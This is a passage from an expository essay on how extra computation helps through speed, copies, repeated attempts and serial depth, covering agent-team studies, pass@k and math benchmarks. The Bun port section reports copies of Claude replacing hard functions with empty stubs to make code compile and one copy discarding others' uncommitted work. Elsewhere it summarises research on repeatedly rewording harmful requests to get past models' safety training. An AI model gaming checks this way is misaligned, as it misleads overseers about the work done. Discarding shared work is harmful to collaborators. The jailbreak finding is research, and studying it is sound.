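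No physical machine could keep accelerating in this way. After about sixty halvings, a step would last less time than light takes to cross an atom. The example still shows that the limits of computation assume only finitely many steps can happen before somebody reads the answer. The same operations could get past those limits if infinitely many steps could happen first, but a machine that is a trillion times faster gets no closer to that because it still completes only finitely many.

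### Amdahl's law

Real tasks usually contain some work that a faster machine speeds up and some that it doesn't. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely the second kind limits the total gain. Let the whole task take one unit of time, and let p be the share that somebody can speed up by a factor of s. That share now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

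S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If nine-tenths of a task runs a thousand times faster, the whole task takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its original time, so it runs about 9.9 times as fast. When a fraction p of the work runs s times faster, that part takes p/s of the original total time. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup S approaches its limit of 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here.

| Share speeded up (p) | Gain when s = 10 | Gain when s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
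|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

The law also applies to a fast mind doing research. Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, with 40 spent thinking, programming and writing and 60 spent waiting for cells to grow. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would finish in slightly over 60 weeks, or about 1.7 times as fast. Vinge's prisoner faces the same limit if the escape depends on a guard who comes round once a day.

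But the law assumes that the division of work stays the same. A very fast thinker could spend the equivalent of centuries analysing old data and might find a plan with only 10 weeks of waiting, making the whole project almost ten times faster. She could also run many experiments at once, if the design of one did not depend on the results of another. Both approaches change the strategy. How far she can change it depends on the subject, and nobody can say in advance how much of biology could be sped up by better planning.

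People also tend to run larger problems on larger machines. In 1988 John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reported speedups of more than a thousand on a 1,024-processor machine. He achieved them by increasing the size of the problem with the size of the machine. The parallel part of the work grew and the serial part hardly did, so p rose towards 1. Amdahl's law still holds in such cases, but it gives the speedup for a fixed task, while Gustafson was asking how large a task the machine could finish in a fixed time.

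### Why copies are cheaper than speed

Chip designers would often prefer one very fast processor, but they have had to settle for many moderately fast ones. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion clock cycles a second in 2004, and its fastest desktop processor of 2024 peaked at 6.2 billion, about 60 per cent more, though newer processors also do more in each cycle. Heat is the main obstacle, because the power a chip uses for switching rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, and a higher frequency generally requires a higher voltage. Distance also limits speed, because light travels only about five centimetres in one cycle at 6 billion cycles a second, and signals in a chip travel more slowly.

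A similar limit applies when a language model generates text. The model cannot begin the next token until it has chosen the current one, and the hardware has to read the weights from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip, announced in 2024, can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so one B200 running this model can generate at most about 114 tokens a second for a single answer. Dividing the weights among several chips raises the limit, because each chip reads only its share, but the chips then have to exchange results many times for every token.

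The same hardware can serve many conversations at once with little extra reading from memory. After reading a weight, the chip can use it in calculations for a hundred separate answers before fetching the next one. Adding copies of a model therefore takes far fewer resources than making one copy a hundred times faster.

Some techniques get around the serial limit without changing the program's behaviour. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The rule for accepting predictions gives every possible answer the same probability it would have with the large model alone. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues reported that their version made generation two to three times faster. The method works because many tokens are easy to predict, and it saves little time when each token depends on a hard calculation in the previous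 one.

### Dividing one task

Copies help most when each can do its part without knowing what the others have found. Guessing passwords comes close to this. In most office work and programming, the copies have to communicate, and communicating takes more work as the group grows.

Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours and divides perfectly, but each member of a team must spend an hour talking with every other member. With n people, each does 100/n hours of work and n − 1 hours of talking. Ten people finish in 19 hours, the shortest possible time. Twenty people need 24 hours, and a hundred people need 100, as long as one person working alone. Fred Brooks made this point about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. A manager who passes messages between teams can reduce the number of conversations, but everyone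 may then have to wait for the manager.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured these drawbacks in teams of AI agents. Each agent was a language model that repeatedly chose an action, such as a web search, and read the result before choosing the next. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrating agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial.

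| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
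| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied enormously. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent tended to do these one after another and not get far with any of them. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although any agent could see both immediately. The team used much of its budget on messages.

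Because the budgets were equal, the 81 per cent gain in finance came from using the same amount of computation differently, through a strategy that the single agent had not adopted. The equal budgets also partly explain the losses in planning, since every message left fewer tokens for reasoning. A team whose members each had a full budget might do better, though it would use more computation and the chain of steps would be no shorter.

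Coordination added many turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team more than triples its turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent. But in a separate test of teams of up to nine, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the best team size varies.

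They also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than their summary suggests. In their statistical model, the threshold comes from an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction is no longer significant once they account for all 260 results coming from just six sets of tasks. The related term that remains significant shows only that scores are higher, with or without a team, on tasks that suit a single agent.

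A later experiment, reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), measured how many tokens different numbers of agents used to build web applications. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose, while total token use continued to climb beyond that point. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent need not produce the best software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests borrowing methods from the study of firms and judging each additional agent by its benefits and drawbacks.

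There is more evidence from human groups, but it is less controlled. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose. His explanation was that the scientific community can absorb only so many discoveries. Someone who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy experiments had run out. The discoverers' first experiment was fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one had become extremely difficult. The original claim rests on one person's counts from lists of notable advances, and both explanations fit those counts. If discoveries are getting harder, faster scientists would run into the same difficulty as more numerous ones.

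### Sixty-four copies and the Bun port

A far larger division of labour took place in May 2026, when copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and translating its 535,496 lines took 11 days. Sumner (2026) describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party, and his account is not a controlled study.

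Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to copies of the model. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide for all the copies. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Within two minutes, the copies were interfering with one another's work because they shared a folder. One set aside every copy's unfinished changes, another restored them, and a third issued a command that discards such changes. Giving each copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and divided the copies among four folders. The disk remained a bottleneck, and a single slow text search could delay file reads and writes for minutes.

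The task was unusually easy to divide. Each Zig file described exactly what its Rust counterpart should do, so a copy could translate one file without waiting for the rest. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a script grouped them by file and distributed them. Bun's existing tests made more than a million individual checks and worked whichever language Bun was written in. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Bun needed another day and a half to pass every test on Linux, and longer on Windows.

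One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the author had written code that released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and that would later have released it again. The code compiled cleanly, but a reviewer caught the mistake. All the copies had the same weights, so the author and the reviewer differed only in what they had read and the instructions they received from the script.

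The group could therefore catch errors that its members made and missed, but this ability came from the script. Sumner also kept changing the script. When Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones to make the code compile, he added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Claude's weights stayed fixed while a person improved the script, so the result is not evidence of what 64 copies would do by themselves.

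According to Bun's website, the work used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Nobody skipped or deleted any tests, though the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most of them came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and reviewers with the same weights as the author may be prone to miss such mistakes too. Willison (2026), a programmer, found evidence that his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code tool already contained the Rust version, which supports the claim that the code works in a widely used product. Nobody has tested Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year.

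A single copy could have done the reviewing by playing every role in turn, starting each with a blank context. Many copies were needed to keep to the schedule, because at 100 tokens a second, one copy would have taken 80 days just to write 690 million tokens, even if it never waited for a compiler or a test.

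## Many independent attempts at one problem

The copies of Claude that translated Bun read and corrected one another's work. Suppose a thousand copies of a language model each produce an answer to the same problem without communicating. Every copy runs the same program, with identical weights, software and instructions, so the answers differ only because the software picks tokens at random. With enough hardware, a thousand attempts take no longer than one. If the group solves a problem that a single copy usually fails, extra computation has reached a new result without any change to the program.

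### The arithmetic of repetition

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular problem is correct. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts do not influence one another, so the probability that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt is correct. Researchers call the probability of this pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

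If each independent attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand attempts include at least one success 63 per cent of the time, and ten thousand do so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A thousand attempts produce one success on average, but the figure is 63 per cent rather than 100 because some batches contain more than one success and others contain none.

Random attempts are slightly wasteful because they can repeat one another. After as many guesses as there are possible strings, the alphabetical search would certainly have found the eight-letter password, while a program that guessed at random without remembering its earlier guesses would have a 63 per cent chance of having found it.

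When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, pass@k depends almost entirely on k times p. A problem with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k. If p is one in a million, ten thousand attempts give only a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem.

### Estimating pass@k

Since p is unknown in advance, an experimenter has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, c of which are correct. The obvious method is to substitute c/n for p in the formula. With two correct answers in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

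That method gives answers that are too low on average. An experiment that happens to underestimate p raises the estimated chance of total failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it, so the errors don't cancel. The standard estimator avoids the problem by counting groups of attempts:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them leave out both correct answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. The method is unbiased because any five of the ten are five independent attempts, so over many repetitions of the experiment, the share of groups of five containing a correct answer averages to the true pass@5.

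The estimator needs at least k attempts, and it gives zero whenever c is zero, even if p is not. Ten thousand failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how many more problems real models solve when given repeated attempts. They used five sets of mathematical and programming tasks and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, which is pass@k averaged over a set of problems.

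The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 faults reported in public software projects. Each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing a project's files, after which the project's own tests check whether the fault is gone. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent and cost $39.

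The relative gains were larger for weaker models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02 per cent to 7.1 per cent on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, which is even smaller, went from 0.27 per cent to 57 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

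With a fixed amount of computation, many attempts by a small model sometimes beat fewer attempts by a large one. On all three mathematics sets, a model with 8 billion weights always had higher coverage than one with 70 billion for the same number of arithmetic operations. On the programming problems, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

The SWE-bench figures are less reliable than they look, because the benchmark's tests can reject valid fixes and accept bad ones. Later in 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 problems from the full SWE-bench. They flagged 61 per cent because the tests might reject a valid fix, and 38 per cent because the description of the fault was too vague. Reem Aleithan and colleagues then examined the successful fixes of an agent based on GPT-4. In about a third of them, the report of the fault or the comments below it already contained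 the solution, and nearly another third passed only because the tests were weak. Rejecting valid fixes makes coverage look too low, while accepting bad ones makes it look too high, and this second error grows with the number of attempts because each of the 250 attempts is another chance for a bad fix to pass. Coverage does rise with more attempts, since it also rose on problems that a proof checker graded, but the exact figure of 56 per cent is not reliable.

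### Why the average improves so slowly

The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults with five attempts at each, and 56 per cent with 250. If the model had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given fault on each attempt, it would have fixed 58 per cent with five attempts and practically all with 250. It must therefore have had a good chance on some faults and a tiny chance, or none, on many others.

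Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law, with its logarithm roughly proportional to a fixed power of k. This is puzzling because the formula for a single problem predicts much faster improvement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. This failure rate falls exponentially with k because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The value of p differs between problems. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1).

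| Attempts | Failure rate on one problem with p = 0.01 | Average failure rate with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | practically 0 | 0.01% |

After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose p, the chance of success on one attempt, is well above 1/k, and probably hasn't solved those whose p is well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves most of the next group of problems, whose p is about a tenth of the previous group's. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each group has a tenth as many problems as the one before.

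Real benchmarks usually have more problems with success rates near zero than an even spread would. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p to the power (b − 1), the negative logarithm of coverage eventually falls in proportion to k to the power −b. (When coverage is high, this logarithm is almost the same as the failure rate.) They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this density near p = 0. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = ½, a tenth of the problems have a success rate below 1 per cent, and dividing the failure rate by ten takes a hundred times as many attempts.

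The data fit this account. For Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially while the average followed a power law. The same held when attackers repeatedly reworded 159 harmful requests to get them past the safety training of several commercial models. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attackers got every request past it within their budget, so it had no group of very resistant requests to slow the fall in the average.

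A power law cannot hold forever on a finite benchmark. Once only one problem remains unsolved, the average falls at that problem's exponential rate, or stops falling if the model cannot solve it. Extrapolating a coverage curve far beyond the attempts already made is therefore risky. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it. In tests on artificial data, this method's error in the exponent was about ten times smaller than that of the usual curve fitting. Any such forecast still depends on a guess about the values of p that are too small to measure.

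### Almost everything is reachable in principle

The last step of a language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function that never gives exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens or rounds their probabilities to zero, every string up to the maximum length has some chance of appearing. Brown and colleagues note that any such model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts.

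Being able to reach a proof in principle barely distinguishes the best sampled model in the world from one that has learned nothing. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of very roughly one in 100,000. Its chance of writing a particular 500-token proof is therefore about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, which is not zero.

Whether repeated attempts succeed depends on how many can be made. If a trained model gives each correct token of that 500-token proof a probability of 90 per cent, its chance of writing the whole proof is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, and no feasible number of attempts will produce it. At 99 per cent per token, the chance is about 0.7 per cent, and a few hundred attempts will probably be enough. Real problems have many acceptable proofs, which helps both models, but the comparison still shows that a modest change in the weights can help more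 than any feasible amount of repetition. It also weakens the argument, common in disputes about reinforcement learning, that training added nothing because the earlier model could have produced the same answer.

### Picking out the correct attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. The owner of the locked file can easily identify the correct attempt because only the right password opens the file. A verifier is anything that distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. Proof checkers are nearly perfect verifiers, and test suites are useful but imperfect ones. Many questions have neither a proof checker nor a test suite.

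Brown and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They then tested common methods of choosing a final answer without seeing the solution, including majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, and a reward model, a separate network that scores each attempt. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent of problems answered correctly.

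Majority voting stalls because it selects the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model reaches the right answer in 5 per cent of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 20 per cent, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting reduces the noise in the model's answers, so it helps only where the right answer is already the most common one. Repetition adds most to coverage on problems where a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

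An imperfect verifier imposes a similar limit. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 10 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. A million attempts would produce more accepted answers, but still only about one in eleven would be correct. The value of repetition on hard problems therefore depends at least as much on the verifier's false-acceptance rate as on the number of attempts.

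### Guessing and reliability

A verifier that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a set of probability problems whose correct answers take only 30 different values. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100 per cent coverage on them with 8,192 attempts per problem. Someone who guessed one of the 30 values at random on each attempt would have a 97 per cent chance of getting a given problem right within 100 attempts. Lucky guesses may also explain some of Pythia-160M's rise to 57 per cent, since many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as answers.

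Cover@τ is the share of problems on which a model's success rate per attempt is at least τ. Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With ten attempts per problem, A's pass@10 is 99.9 per cent and B's is still 50. A also scores higher on Cover@0.2, with 100 per cent against 50. But on Cover@0.8, A scores zero and B scores 50 per cent, because A doesn't solve any problem reliably.

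Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. When k = 1, all thresholds count equally, but when k = 1,000, 99 per cent of the weight falls on thresholds below about 0.005. As a result, pass@1,000 is almost the same whether a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts or every time. Dragoi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder or altered versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, including the probability problems. On average, the model succeeded at least a fifth of the time on 15 per cent of the problems, and at least four-fifths of the time on 1 per cent.

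Cover@τ measures reliability and detects guessing only indirectly. A guesser with 30 options passes any threshold below 3.3 per cent, while a sound method that the model finds once in a thousand attempts fails every threshold that Dragoi and colleagues report. The appropriate measure depends on whether wrong attempts can be identified and discarded. A person who gets one answer and can't check it needs a high τ. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 999 failed proofs and keep the valid one, and lucky guesses aren't a concern because nobody can write a valid proof of any length by picking from 30 options.

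### Hard mathematics problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* contains a small example of how uneven success rates are. Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures AI progress, and FrontierMath is its collection of difficult problems with known answers. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved six of the 48 hardest problems in one run and six in another, and eight in all, so the runs had four problems in common. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, two runs of six would have shared about one. (The software around the model differed between the runs, so they were not exact repeats.)

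In longer series of runs, the total number of problems solved levelled off. After 32 runs of the standard GPT-5, Epoch AI concluded in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that another hundred would not uncover many more problems the model could solve. Epoch pooled these with runs of many other models and estimated that the combined total would probably stay below 70 per cent. In June 2026, a single newer model scored 87 per cent on the three easier tiers and 88 per cent on the hardest one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the newer model solved problems that more runs of the older ones would not have solved.

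It is harder to find out how many attempts preceded a success when the problem was previously unsolved. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce successes but not failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 on a database that tried to count both. It put the success rate of AI attempts at problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős at 1 to 2 per cent, with most of the successes on easier problems. Without such a count, an outsider cannot distinguish a problem that a model solves half the time from one that it solved for only one of a thousand people who tried.

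Adamczewski and Bloom designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to test models on a fixed budget and publish their failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 problems open in August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

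Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the software around it. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
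| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Numbers of edges in graphs that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form a set in which no two subsets have the same sum, and the largest of the first n powers is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest member of any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, by using matrices to construct sets whose largest member is below any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

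The costs suggest that the rise from two problems to five came from longer attempts as well as more of them. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's limit. Astra disproved problem 1 in the original run, for $405, so that problem took a longer attempt rather than an additional one. Astra was able to overspend because Adamczewski and Bloom had at first metered its spending at a cheaper model's prices, and they later excluded the result.

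Problem 548 is better evidence for repetition. Because of the same pricing error, the failed attempt in the original run had used at least $545, yet a fresh attempt succeeded for $363, although the software may also have differed. Problem 571 took $617, slightly more than any attempt in the original run could use, so the larger budget and the fresh attempt may both have helped. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would like to see a systematic study that varies the budget and the number of attempts separately.

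The repeated successes also suggest that a fixed program need not have a fixed strategy. On a first, superficial reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. The model's weights were identical in every attempt, and only the random choice of tokens and small details of the set-up differed.

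The original run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so solving the three additional problems cost about $200,000 more. Such a slowdown is expected when success rates across problems range from nearly 100% to almost zero.

Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. These failures make an average success rate above about 1.7 per cent unlikely, but they are consistent with a rate of 1 per cent or one of 10⁻²³. If the rate were 1 per cent on every problem, 172 failures in a row would still happen about 18 per cent of the time, and a hundred attempts at each problem would solve nearly two-thirds of the 56, for about $1.7 million at $300 an attempt.

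Spending more on the same model has also raised scores in a test with human graders, though not through independent attempts alone. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, gave ten problems to several systems in October. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times the price.

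Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a release that OpenAI described on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced them, using on average about as much computation per result as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000, and Epoch's figure is $300. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

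If that is accurate, most of OpenAI's new solutions came from a different program, not from many more attempts by Astra. The comparison is still rough, because Epoch's models had to write a complete Lean proof within their budget, while Leech and colleagues count such proofs for only 42 per cent of OpenAI's results. They also note that OpenAI has already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release covers 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems posed. OpenAI's average of three hours is per result, so it does not measure the computation spent on the thousands of problems that the model did not solve.

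## Longer chains of dependent steps

A magician hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups a thousand times, announcing each shuffle. Someone who follows the ball has to take a thousand steps in order, because each shuffle moves the ball from wherever the previous one left it. Extra independent guesses don't help, because each has a one-in-five chance of being right and the guesser can't tell which one is right.

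A group can still finish sooner than one person by dividing up the shuffles. Each shuffle is a permutation, a rule that sends the cup in every position to a new position, and any two successive permutations can be combined into one with the same effect. Five hundred people can each combine one pair of shuffles at the same time, 250 people can then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one permutation remains that has the effect of all thousand shuffles. This takes 999 combinations, about as many steps as one person following the ball, but only ten rounds.

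### Depth and width

Computer scientists study such savings with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of gates that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its width is roughly the number of gates that work at the same time. Depth measures how long a computation takes when processors are unlimited. Because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

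Complexity classes group problems by the circuits that solve them. In every class below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n.

| Class | Depth and gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC⁰ | As AC⁰, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Multiplying, sorting |
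| NC¹ | Depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | Tracking five cups |
| NC | Depth up to a fixed power of log n | Solving a set of linear equations |
| P | Any depth, within polynomial time | Evaluating a given circuit |

Each class contains all those above it, but only one pair of neighboring classes has been proved to differ. TC⁰ circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot. Nobody has proved even that TC⁰ differs from P, though most complexity theorists believe that it does, and that the classes between them differ too.

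Tracking five cups lies on the first of these unproved boundaries. David Barrington showed in 1986 that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a chain of permutations of five objects. If a constant-depth circuit could also track the cups, then constant-depth circuits could solve every problem in NC¹. TC⁰ circuits can track four cups, because permutations of four objects break down into simpler operations that amount to counting.

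### Rule 110

Other chains seem much harder to divide than the cups. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change colour together according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell on its right is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. With enough processors, all the cells in a row can change at once, so a wide row takes no longer than a narrow one. But the rule computes each new row from the previous one, so the thousandth row depends on the 999th.

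Combining steps in pairs fails for Rule 110 because the combined rules grow too large. Two updates have the same effect as one update of a more complicated rule, but a cell's colour after two updates depends on five cells instead of three, so the new rule's table has 32 entries instead of eight. The table for ten updates has about two million entries, and the table for a hundred has about 3 × 10⁶⁰. By contrast, combining two permutations of five cups produces a permutation no larger than either of them.

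For some cellular automata, a later row can be calculated without working out all the rows before it. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After 1,024 updates, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was black at the start.

No such shortcut is known for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting its cells is P-complete. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by an easily parallelised computation. If shallow circuits of polynomial size could predict Rule 110, they could therefore solve every problem in P. The standard example of a P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on a given input.

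Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem inherently serial if no circuit family of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (a fixed power of log n) solves it. They write that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in order, without shortcuts. That claim is stronger than anything yet proved. P-completeness shows only that Rule 110 is inherently serial if any problem in P is, and it doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as a method whose number of sequential steps is the square root of the number of rows.

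### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then processes it. The hardware handles all the positions in a layer at the same time. A longer text adds positions to each layer but adds no layers, so the number of dependent steps in one pass stays the same.

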